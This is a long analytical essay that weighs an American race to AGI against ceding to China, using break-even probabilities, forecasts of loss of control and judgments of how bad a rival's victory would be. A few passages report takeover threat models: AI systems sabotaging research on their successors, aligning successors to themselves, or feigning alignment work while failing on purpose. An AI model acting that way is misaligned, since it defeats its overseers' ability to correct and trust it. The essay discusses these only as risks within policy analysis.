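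A long pause has dangers of its own. Alexander guesses that over 30 years there would be a 5% chance of humanity destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. He calls these fake numbers, but they make it possible to see what delay would cost. The consortium in the post takes about 20 years longer than America would in a race, and at Alexander's rates those years would carry a 10% risk. Changing the assumptions about the agreement gives a wide range of thresholds:

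| What changes | Chance of agreement needed to beat racing |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the post's figures) | 12% |
| The consortium has a 10% risk of catastrophe | 18% |
| The consortium's 20 extra years carry Alexander's other risks | 20% |
| There is a 30% chance that China cheats and wins | 21% |
| If talks fail, America races with a 50% chance of winning | 3% |

The last row makes the biggest difference. In the post, a government that fails to get an agreement gives up the race. A real government could resume racing, though it would have lost some of its lead during the talks. If the talks lowered America's chance of winning by three percentage points, they would be worth trying even if they were very unlikely to succeed, and Alexander's 15% would be more than enough.

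The usual reason for rejecting a treaty is the risk of cheating. One participant in the debate about pausing AI thought an international treaty had a decent chance of being enforceable, but opposed it because of the risk of secret development. By the post's figures, a signed agreement would be better than a race unless China had about a two-in-three chance of cheating and winning. The objection is stronger against spending years on talks that will probably fail, if America pauses AI development during them.

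Alexander is more hopeful about the long run. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before people lose the ability to stop AI from eliminating them. He allows for AI accidents that frighten governments and for an American administration that is keener on a deal. He also allows for America never trying, which is fairly likely given the lobbying power of its technology companies.

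The 40% should not be compared directly with the thresholds in the table, because part of it covers agreements that come after years of racing, and a country that races now keeps some of that chance. If racing did not reduce the 40% at all, the chance of an agreement would raise the value of racing too. The decision depends on how much more likely an agreement becomes if America holds back or asks for one early, which Alexander does not estimate.

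Some supporters of restraint think a government would stop its own companies from building AGI even without an agreement. They argue that a government that believed AGI would escape control would forbid it, because the AI would remove that government from power too. If two governments did this, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else. This argument is good when the risk is very high, but at the 10% or 20% in the post, a government might reasonably hope to keep control, and would still worry about the other country's companies.

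### An exchange rate between losing and dying

An economist would instead measure the harm of defeat by how much poorer it makes the loser. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, assumes that the losing side ends up with 70% to 80% of the winner's consumption. This range is based on Japan, whose GDP per person in 1980, 35 years after its defeat, was about 77% of America's.

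People who lose 30% of their consumption lose less than 30% of what makes life worth living, so v is higher than the 0.7 or 0.8 this might suggest. Economists measure the difference by asking how many years' worth of consumption people would give up for an extra year of life. Currie uses six for Americans today. With the thesis's simplest utility function, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a 30% cut takes away about 6% of the value of being alive, so v is about 0.94.

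People will give up more consumption for a longer life as they get richer. Currie calculates that someone who would give up 15 years of consumption for one year of life would accept up to a 2% risk of death for a 30% rise in consumption, which makes v about 0.98 on the common scale. If an unopposed rival had a 15% risk of losing control, the break-even probability would be 20% for today's Americans and 17% for these richer people. Treating 75% of the consumption as a v of 0.75 would wrongly give 36%.

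Of all the estimates, this one gives the exchange rate least favorable to racing, and it leaves out most of what people fear about losing. Japan lost to a democracy, and its people were not living under foreign rule in 1980. Consumption also does not measure freedom. The calculation is mainly useful for answering a purely economic case for racing, because a larger share of the wealth cannot justify much extra risk of death for people who are already comfortable.

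Currie puts this exchange rate into a race based on Armstrong's model. Each unit of AI use adds 10% to growth and about 1% to the risk of extinction. A planner with no competitor would stop at 40 units, with consumption at 55 times its starting level and a 67% chance of survival. A leader with a head start of 1.8 units has to go to about 139 units before its rival would rather lose than overtake it. Consumption would then be a million times its starting level, and the chance of survival would be 25%. With a head start of 3.6 units, the leader could stop at 40 units and still win.

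The rival gives up in this model because it has become so rich that coming second no longer matters much. Racing by itself pushes v toward 1. Currie doubts that such wealth would be the main deterrent in a real race, where he would expect each further step to become more dangerous. He finds it hard to imagine China dropping out because America promised enough growth for everyone. There is also reason to distrust the absolute numbers, because even the careful planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for more consumption, which few people would want a planner to do.

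A second model in the thesis tries to describe the actual rivals more closely. The follower pays 1.6 times as much for computing power, based on America's advantage over China. The risk is 90% if nobody spends anything on safety, but spending can remove nine-tenths of it. The leader can deter the follower by investing more in capabilities, which makes overtaking expensive, or in safety, which makes defeat easier to accept. Currie suggests that China might therefore demand extra American safety measures in return for not racing. This would cost less than a joint project, but the forum estimate doesn't account for it.

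### False precision

It is reasonable to be suspicious of a conclusion that rests on the difference between 0.754 and 0.722, because almost all of the uncertainty is in the inputs. With 100,000 draws, the sampling error in that difference is about 0.002, too small to explain the gap, so running more draws would not make the result much more reliable.

The table below shows how much changing just two of these inputs affects the value of racing minus the value of ceding. A positive number favors racing. All other inputs are the same as in the post.

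| America's risk if it wins | China's risk after ceding: 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.028 | +0.015 | +0.057 | +0.100 |
| 10% | −0.053 | −0.010 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| 15% | −0.078 | −0.036 | +0.007 | +0.049 |
| 20% | −0.104 | −0.061 | −0.019 | +0.024 |

Half of the cells favor racing and half favor ceding. Nobody in 2024 knew enough about either country's laboratories to say confidently which cell was right, and the table doesn't address the values, which people disagree about even more. An adviser who told a president that calculation had shown racing to be better would be misusing the post.

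The author did not present it as a final answer, and said the aim was to get people to state their own numbers and criticize the ones in the post. This partly worked. The first serious commenter raised two questions that years of argument about pausing AI can miss: whether China would win if America held back, and whether a hurried America would be safer than an unhurried China.

The same commenter later defended his model after his critic called his treatment of the subject extremely superficial. He said he had spent less than an hour on it, that every model is too simple, and that he wanted to know what was wrong with this one in particular. The critic had already objected to its assumption about who wins if America pauses. It would have been much harder to correct a bare claim that racing is dangerous.

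He also described the kind of argument he wanted to hear from people who think a careful AI company should stay in front. In his example, which used illustrative numbers, the company has a 30% chance of using AI to solve alignment, pausing alone would make a global pause only three percentage points more likely, and there is a 50% chance that the company in second place would make an acceptable attempt at alignment. If that attempt would be just as likely to succeed, pausing would leave a 15% chance of a good outcome, or about 18% with the added chance of a global pause. Both are below 30%, so the company should stay in front. Pausing would match staying in front only if it made a global pause about 18 points more likely.

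## Forecasts of loss of control, and how much racing adds

Many people besides the forum author have estimated the risk of an AI disaster, but nearly all give a single overall figure. The break-even calculation requires separate risks for racing (q_race) and ceding (q_cede). An overall figure averages over races, treaties and delays, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is. Someone who says 20% may think the risk is 30% with a race and 10% without one, or 20% either way.

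Those two beliefs lead to different choices. By the break-even formula, racing pays only if

v < (1 − q_race)/(1 − q_cede)

Under the first belief, the chance of keeping control is 70% with racing and 90% with ceding, so racing is the better choice only for someone whose v is below about 0.78. Under the second, racing is better at any v below 1.

### The questions behind the forecasts

Katja Grace, who argues that AI is not an arms race, also leads the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors, reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential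 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very large figures, which raised the mean. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

That question set no date and did not mention a race. It also covered any route from AI to disaster, so a researcher who mainly feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses could have given the same answer as one who feared misaligned AI. The median doubled to 10% in the next round, which surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*. Both rounds were well before the acceleration that Amodei described in 2026.

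In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave it 3%. Globaia reports both figures and warns that published forecasts answer at least four different questions. These two figures cover only extinction, so they exclude a world in which misaligned AI ruled over living people. Also in 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, an outcome closer to loss of control as defined here.

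Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a version of Grace's question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from Grace's results partly to the audience having chosen to attend and partly to a parenthesis the organizers added to the question, which included the word "unimpeded". If the added words did raise the answers, people may see much more danger in unrestrained development than their overall forecasts suggest, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the wording from the other causes.

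Individuals disagree even more. Insiders call a person's estimate their p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some people on the list are estimating the chance of extinction, and others the chance of a permanent loss of power.

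In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people could no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population, given the effort companies now put into safety. If that doesn't happen, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. The combined chance is 44%, but this shouldn't be used as the risk of losing control, because the 30% covers other outcomes too. It includes partly misaligned AI, which belongs in q, but also AI that faithfully serves an abhorrent regime, which belongs in v, and nuclear war and engineered plagues on the way to superintelligence.

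The best-known high figure, a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, assumes that AI development proceeds at full speed. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives this figure for the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its example, that period lasts 18 months at full speed. The forecasters offer these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment. Still, an estimate of risk at full speed is much closer to q_race than a survey answer about AI in general.

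### What an overall figure can settle

If we treat an overall forecast of loss of control as the risk when racing, it can at least narrow the range. The limit on v then depends on how much of that risk ceding the race would remove.

| Forecast, treated as q_race | Racing pays if v is below: ceding removes none of the risk | Ceding removes half | Ceding removes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 1 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
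| AI experts in the same tournament, 3% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| AI researchers' median, December 2024, 10% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Alexander, 20% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Samotsvety, 25% | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| AI Futures Project, 75% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The more dangerous people think AI is, the more they need to know how much of the danger comes from racing. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters doesn't need to know, because even if racing caused all of the danger, it would be the better choice unless the rival's safe win were at least 99.6% as good as one's own. For someone who accepts the 75%, that limit could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how much of the danger racing causes.

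Safety evaluations of current models do not supply that number. METR, which evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and many companies have given it information for its Frontier Risk Report. According to the AI Futures Project, the report contains no quantitative estimate of risk.

A low estimate for current models would not carry over to AGI. A model too weak to take power is safe whatever its aims, so its record is little evidence about a successor strong enough to do so. The way companies build models will also change. The AI Futures Project worries about the stage when AI systems do most of the research on their successors, because a misaligned system could then sabotage the work or align the next model to itself. Alexander adds that such a system might pretend to work on alignment while deliberately failing. Tests of one company's models also show only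 how they turned out at the pace that company chose, while q_cede is about another builder working at a different pace.

### Careful and rushed builders

Very few people have estimated the difference that pace makes. Alexander's gap between a careful alignment team and a rushed one is 20 percentage points. He does not say where in that gap his overall 20% falls, but this turns out not to matter much:

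| Risk with a careful team | Risk with a rushed team | Racing pays if v is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.60 |

If the careful team's risk is 20% or less, the limit stays between 0.75 and 0.80. Anyone who thinks the rival's safe win would be at least 80% as good as their own should then cede, provided that racing would mean a rushed team and ceding would mean a careful one. But the gap in risk between the two teams also reflects their quality, and an unopposed Chinese laboratory might still have a mediocre team.

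Alexander expects time to help because AI may solve the problem itself. He thinks a system no smarter than the best human researchers might be enough, since a company could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries. For this to work, such systems would have to arrive, and have time to do the research, before systems that could take over. A race shortens the time between the arrival of the first kind of system and the second.

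He also estimates that the risk would be 50% instead of 20% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged them to. If a race pushed American companies down to that level while an unopposed rival kept up today's safety effort, racing would be the better choice only if v were below 0.63. But Alexander was not describing a race, and companies that fear a catastrophe may keep spending on safety even when they are in a hurry.

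The AI Futures Project thinks regulation could reduce its 75% risk estimate to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum. An American government deciding whether to regulate would not need v, because it expects to win either way, and should choose the safer policy. The figures can be used to compare racing with ceding only if an unopposed China would be as careful as a regulated America. On that assumption, racing would be better than ceding only if v were below 0.42.

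*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives an even wider range, from a 7% risk of AI takeover under its most ambitious plan to 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort. Using these figures as q_cede and q_race gives a limit of 0.27. But the plans differ mainly in how much political will there is to reduce the risk, and a country does not create that will in its rival by dropping out of the race.

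*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would degrade both safety practices and their regulation, but does not quantify the effect. It also argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, q_cede could be low, since China might build superintelligence slowly or not at all if the United States did not race, and an American sprint could prompt China to race.

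### Three laboratories and a common rule

The most detailed attempt to calculate the effect of racing is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan. It models three laboratories during the same 18-month period that the AI Futures Project considers. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

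In the model, using a powerful system carries risk every month, and each step of training a more powerful one adds further risk. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower therefore means reaching each stage with more safety knowledge, but also facing its monthly risk for longer.

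A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Each laboratory bears only its own share of the damage its speed may cause, and it gains by getting ahead. A one-year lead multiplies its odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by 2.5. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories, chosen to maximize their combined payoff.

| | Higher-risk case | Lower-risk case |
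|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if all three race | 75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Difference | 69 points | 21 points |
| Limit on v if these were q_race and q_cede | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The first row is an assumption. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and the 25% from Samotsvety, so the model does not confirm either. The second row is a result, but it depends on the benefit of safety research, which Gan sets so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, the project's figure for regulated development. The common rule then lengthens the 18 months to 69, and the modeled risk falls to 5.8% if safety research keeps reducing it at the same rate throughout. If the rule can delay AI by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%.

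That limit is realistic for America acting alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American development halted, China would take about a year to catch up.

Better safety work does not remove the difference between racing and restraint. If all three laboratories had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share devoted to safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

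### Why a common rule is not ceding

Under a rule that binds every laboratory, each has the same one-in-three chance of winning as in the race, and a much better chance of surviving to benefit. How bad it would be to lose hardly affects the choice between the rule and the race, because the chance of losing is the same in both. A side that cedes, by contrast, has to accept its rival's victory, and the rival can still go as fast as it likes.

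In the case closest to ceding in Gan's paper, one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two choose their own pace. By the model's formulas, the slower laboratory finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. The rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. About 14 of those 18 points come from having one fewer laboratory racing, and only about four from the rivals slowing down.

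If the risk is 75% with racing and 57% with ceding, racing to a guaranteed victory is the better choice when v is below 0.58. Using the common rule's 5.8% for q_cede instead would put that limit at 0.27. One of three equal competitors would win only a third of the time, which lowers the limit from 0.58 to about 0.3. Ceding is then the better choice for anyone who thinks the winner's world would be half as good as their own.

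The risk after one country withdraws depends heavily on how many builders remain. By Gan's formulas, a laboratory with no competitor would choose the same pace as under the common rule, with a 5.8% risk. Two laboratories racing each other would run a 53% risk. An American withdrawal might therefore make the world much safer if China had a single national project, but the benefit would be much smaller if two Chinese companies were still racing each other. Forecasts that treat China as one builder leave out this difference.

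### Why the limits differ so much

The estimated differences imply limits on v from 0.27 to 0.80. All except the adjusted figure for one laboratory in three assume that racing guarantees victory. In Alexander's case, with risks of 10% and 30%, a 60% chance of winning would lower the limit from 0.78 to 0.68 if a Chinese winner were equally rushed.

Some of this spread comes from comparing different things, such as a regulated America, an excellent safety team and a worldwide rule. The rest reflects disagreement about how dangerous a hurried project would be and how much extra time would improve safety. The second question gets far less attention than p(doom), but in Gan's model slowing down makes sense only if safety knowledge grows with time. Otherwise it would only prolong the exposure to danger, so the racing laboratories would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

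Two people with opposite forecasts can therefore reach the same decision. An optimist who thinks alignment is easy expects a slower builder to reduce the risk only a little. A pessimist who thinks no feasible delay would solve alignment may also believe that racing adds almost no risk, though when the risk is that high, even one added percentage point matters. The case for ceding the race is strongest for people in between, who think alignment is hard but that a patient builder could probably solve it.

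How much racing adds also depends on how much a lead is worth. In Gan's higher-risk case, if a head start mattered half as much, the three laboratories would take 29 months instead of 18 and the risk would be 49%; if it mattered twice as much, the risk would be 81%. How much a lead is worth is a question about markets and military power more than about alignment, and experts on neural networks have no special authority on it.

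Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements, for instance by showing whether an extra year of safety research makes new models measurably easier to control. For now, forecasters mostly have to decide whom to trust. Alexander says that most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, while most other AI experts and ordinary people are more optimistic. He gives the two groups about equal weight, and says his relative optimism probably comes from not understanding the alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws.

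## Judgments of how bad a rival's victory would be

On the forecasts above, racing is worthwhile only for someone whose v is below a limit between 0.27 and 0.80, depending on how much danger racing adds. Most people who say that China must not win have never worked out whether their own v is below such a limit. To do that, they would have to predict how long a winner's lead would last, what China would do with a lasting lead, and what their own side would do in the same position.

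### Whether a lead would last

Aschenbrenner's argument for accepting risk depends on the rival's victory being permanent. If the rival's lead fades, the loser spends some years behind and then lives in a world that no country controls, much as it would if it had won and later lost its own lead. The more likely a lead is to fade, the closer v comes to 1.

Suppose someone values lasting Chinese dominance at 0.3 and thinks a world nobody dominates would be as good as one their own side dominates. Their v is then 1 − 0.7 × (the chance that a lead lasts).

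In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), working at RAND, simulated two competing economies 4,000 times to find out when an early lead in AGI lasts. In the model, better AI spreads through the economy faster, wider use produces lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and catch-up investment help the follower close the gap. Each run gives the leader a head start of three months to two years and draws the strength of these effects at random from wide ranges.

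| Length of head start | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs with a hundredfold income gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

The ranges reflect how quickly investment responds to success. In the remaining runs the gap keeps growing, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader is only about 30% richer on average.

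These percentages mostly reflect how often the model produces an intelligence explosion, Sytsma's term for the leader's AI progress feeding on itself, and are not probabilities. The ranges in the model lead to an explosion in about five-eighths of all runs, and 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap include one. A hundredfold gap therefore appears in roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion and 5% of those without one.

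Readers can substitute their own forecast. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a one-in-four chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 24%. If such a gap meant lasting dominance, v in the example would be 0.83 and, with q_cede at 15%, the break-even probability would be 29%. Under the same assumptions, someone certain of an explosion would have a v of 0.46 and a break-even probability of 61%, even if the two agreed completely about Chinese rule.

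Even a hundredfold gap might not amount to dominance. Sytsma stresses that economic superiority does not by itself let a country coerce others, and that a country can in principle regain a lost position. A country a hundred times poorer than the leader could be richer than it is today and still have nuclear weapons. When there is an intelligence explosion, the gap takes about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks a lead could become decisive within months.

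A follower that waits for proof may act too late. Sytsma also simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer, then restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its growth in hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those with one. However, the upper end of the model's range for self-improvement assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. A rival that automated its own research a few months later would be much harder to leave behind.

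Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would be enough to dominate rivals. An AI at capability level 30 might let its owner dominate a country whose AI is at level 15, but not one whose AI is at level 29. A country that falls behind can also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, most observers put AI companies at the second or third level, and only the fifth would stop a determined state. If theft failed, the country might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. That would shorten the lead, though the resulting war could be catastrophic.

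An intelligence explosion might overcome these obstacles, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make loss of control more likely. This complicates the case for racing, because a rival's safe victory is most likely to be permanent when nobody is likely to win safely. Someone who lowers v because they expect an explosion should also raise both risks. With v at 0.46, raising q_cede from 15% to 50% reduces the extra risk that racing can add, before it becomes worse than losing, from 46 percentage points to 27.

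To reflect their doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, but they leave the payoff for holding back while the rival races at 0. That seems inconsistent, since they also say that losing would be much less frightening if the winner could not dominate everyone. Each side gets 1 if both race, so if losing were worth more than 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

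A lead can also fade because the winner won't do what is needed to keep it. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay addressed to supporters of racing, asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. It could hack Chinese projects, bomb Chinese data centers, share its AGI, or enjoy rapid growth until China caught up. The United States faced a similar choice after 1945, when attacking the Soviet Union might have preserved its nuclear monopoly. It did not attack, and the monopoly ended.

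The same question applies to a Chinese victory. Anyone who sets v low because Chinese dominance would last should be able to explain how China would stop America from building its own AGI a year later. An easy method, such as using a superintelligence to disable American laboratories without a war, would also let America make its own victory permanent. If China couldn't stop America, both countries will eventually have AGI whoever comes first, and v should be close to 1.

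### What China would do with lasting dominance

One forum writer, who is not American, wondered whether their support for the United States came only from having more American friends than Chinese ones. The writer judges futures by the total welfare in them, giving no separate weight to democracy or human rights, and expects most people in a Chinese-led future to live fairly well. The writer argues that governments repress people because they fear losing power, and that a party with superintelligence might have so little to fear that it could tolerate protest. Superintelligence could also supply the information that central planners have always lacked, and prevent disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The hope for more freedom is the weakest part of this argument because, as the writer admits, authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure.

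The writer still prefers an American lead, because a Chinese-led future would probably lack most of the value it could have had. Over a civilization spread across the universe, the gap between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous. In the writer's view, concern for women, minorities and animals developed mainly in the West, and open societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but does far better in this respect, which suggests that the difference comes from the system of government.

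This makes v low only if an American-led future is much more likely to be excellent than a Chinese-led one. Suppose the future will be either fairly good, worth 10, or excellent, worth 100. If the chance of an excellent future is 50% under American leadership and 5% under Chinese leadership, the averages are 55 and 14.5, and v is 0.26. If the chances are 20% and 10%, v is 0.68. The writer gives reasons for expecting a difference but does not estimate its size.

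The 2024 forum estimate also holds that most of the future's value lies in space and that realizing it requires long moral reflection first, but it expects almost every government to handle this badly. If America would also waste most of the future, China's failure to use it is little reason to race. This is partly why the post values a safe Chinese victory at 84% to 89% of an American one.

The author also argues that ordinary life in China is mostly work, family and friends, and would not give up 10% of a lifespan to avoid living that way. This alone implies a v above 0.9 for anyone who cares only about quality of life. The author describes Xi Jinping as less callous than the worst dictators, but calls the genocide of the Uyghurs a glaring exception and does not try to quantify how bad it is. China's escape from poverty since 1975 counts in its favor. But the party built this record while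 it needed soldiers, police and workers to cooperate, and Aschenbrenner fears a party that no longer needs their cooperation.

The author also relays the question of whether anyone in Europe today would notice if Carthage had beaten Rome. They probably wouldn't, but two thousand years of invasions, revolutions and new religions have changed Europe since. A government that could prevent all such changes would have a more lasting effect.

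History gives some idea of the range of possible outcomes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost all of private life, and 30% to authoritarian regimes, which leave people some freedom. Democracies account for less than 3%. The two Koreas began with the same culture, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer than North Koreans and far freer. China has been both totalitarian and authoritarian within living memory, so a person's v depends partly on whether they expect a dominant Communist Party to behave as it did under Mao or as it does now.

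### Would a jealous party build safer AI?

Some common arguments against a Chinese victory are about whether China would keep control of its AI. They belong in q_cede, because v describes only what happens if China keeps control. Suppose someone thinks that a safe Chinese victory would be worth 0.8 and that an unopposed China would have a 30% risk of losing control. The break-even probability is then 44%. If this person also lowers v to 0.56 because China is careless, they count the carelessness twice, and the break-even probability rises to 61%.

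The writer who prefers an American lead makes two safety arguments. The first is that fewer people in China understand the danger of misalignment, which is a reason to raise q_cede. The second is that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would be rushing. This second argument applies if China narrowly wins a race, but not if America gives up and leaves China far ahead.

Another essayist began from the usual view that America must win and became much less sure. The essayist argues that a party obsessed with keeping power should regard a data center full of geniuses as an invasion force, so people who think worst of the Chinese Communist Party should trust it most to prevent a rogue AI. The essayist also points out that China has turned down advanced Nvidia chips that America was willing to sell, to build up its own chip industry, and has publicized court rulings that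 protect workers from replacement by AI. A government determined to win at any cost would not be expected to do either. But both could have ordinary economic or political motives, and they don't show that Chinese officials are worried about losing control of AI.

The essayist also sees how this could fail. Officials in a dictatorship may hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl. A worried engineer in China would have to report the problem privately to the Party and hope that someone listened, while an American engineer could go to the press. Chinese laboratories also appear to put less effort into safety research. The essayist found no good evidence that Chinese models deceive more than American ones do, though some people worry that censorship teaches Chinese models to deceive.

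A commenter objected that a party concerned above all with its own power would also want to use AI to enforce loyalty, and that AI might do this better than human officials. The Party's jealousy of its power is then a reason to lower both q_cede and v, and those two changes have opposite effects on the break-even probability. With v at 0.8, lowering q_cede from 15% to 5% reduces the break-even probability from 32% to 24%. Lowering v to 0.72 as well would bring it back to about 32%.

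### What one's own side would do

The calculation gives one's own safe win a value of 1. A safe win means only that somebody controls the AI, so it need not be a victory for democracy. The forum estimate gives a 35% chance that the people in charge of American AI would start ignoring the public and take all power for themselves.

An American victory would lose much of its advantage if it led to a permanent dictatorship at home. Suppose such a dictatorship and lasting Chinese rule would each be 60% as good as a democratic American victory. If American democracy were certain to survive, v would be 0.6 and the break-even probability 49%. With a 35% chance of dictatorship, an American victory is worth only 0.86 on average, which raises v to 0.70 (0.6/0.86) and lowers the break-even probability to 41%.

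People disagree about which Americans would control a superintelligence. One commenter thought an obedient Chinese superintelligence might be no worse than an American one under the present administration, but expected the next administration to be better and would trust the heads of AI companies over the Chinese Communist Party. The essayist replied that the companies would probably not get to choose, because the government would take over any project that came close to superintelligence.

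Racing may also make a seizure of power more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to find out what its government is doing. If that is right, an American victory after a race is worth less than one without a race, and an estimate of v based on comparing China with today's America is too low.

The best argument for expecting better of America is that democracies can correct their mistakes. In the comments on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist objected that the United States had presented liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone while supporting the killing of 500,000 to one million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966. One of the essay's writers agreed that America bears substantial responsibility, but replied that such crimes violate liberal principles and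 that courts, elections and a free press help democracies expose and correct them.

That is a good reason to have preferred American power to Chinese power over the past century, but it holds in the future only if those institutions survive. A president with an obedient army of machines could ignore a court or cancel an election. So the argument supports a low v only for someone who expects American institutions to constrain whoever controls the AI.

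### Human rule compared with AI rule

Some people think it matters little which humans win. In one version of this argument, money and power are useless both if misaligned AI kills everyone and if aligned AI creates a utopia. Any likely winner would also create a utopia that almost everyone would enjoy. On this view, nearly all of the possible loss comes from losing control, so v is close to 1.

A more cynical version also gives a fairly high v. A commenter who holds it expects powerful people to waste vast resources competing for status, but also to look after everyone else's basic needs because doing so would take almost none of their resources. The commenter is less confident about this if one person holds all the power.

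Another participant replied that utopia as most governments in history imagined it would have meant death or misery for most other people. This participant still wanted an international ban on AGI rather than for America to race. A low v is an argument for racing only when the alternative is a rival's victory.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics who control an obedient AI. A misaligned AI might kill everyone because people were in its way, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer. A fanatic might want his enemies to suffer, and might still want it after careful reflection. An AI that did exactly what Stalin wanted would count as a safe win in the formula, but the result could be worse than extinction.

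To find out how common such wishes are, the researchers surveyed people in several countries. They asked whether hell, if it did not exist, should be created to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only respondents who agreed, who also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. These people made up 11% to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

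These figures come from the 1,084 people left after the researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the sample for failing attention checks, admitting to dishonest answers or contradicting themselves. A forum reader noticed that, in an unfiltered table, a quarter of Chinese participants thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. The researchers replied that the unfiltered data contained many careless answers, and that the figure fell from 58% to 10% after filtering. The reader still suspected that careless answers were more common in the Chinese sample and that filtering had not removed them all.

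Random clicking probably doesn't explain the main result. "Forever" was the last of 11 options, so someone who agreed with the first statement half the time and chose a duration at random would meet the conditions less than 5% of the time. The results were also similar without any filtering. People who habitually pick the most extreme answer could still inflate the figures, perhaps by different amounts in different countries. Even a perfect survey of the public would be weak evidence about the few people who would control a superintelligence.

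Still, a small chance of such a future can matter a great deal. The forum estimate draws the value of a safe Chinese victory after a race from a wide bell curve, about 5% of which lies below the value of extinction, compared with almost none of its curve for an American victory. The estimate's averages already include these low draws, so the draws are not a further reason to lower v.

Someone who fears eternal suffering would give it far more weight than a bell curve does. Suppose a future of deliberate torture is 20 times as far below loss of control as a good American victory is above it, and v would otherwise be 0.8. If each country's victory has a 1% chance of leading to such a future, v falls to 0.75 and the break-even probability rises from 32% to 36%. The chance of torture is the same whoever wins, but it makes both victories less attractive compared with loss of control. If the chance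 is 2% for China and 1% for America, v falls to 0.49 and the break-even probability rises to 59%. Nobody can estimate such chances to within one percentage point, so people who weigh extreme suffering this heavily are unlikely to find a reliable break-even probability.

### The same forecasts, different judges

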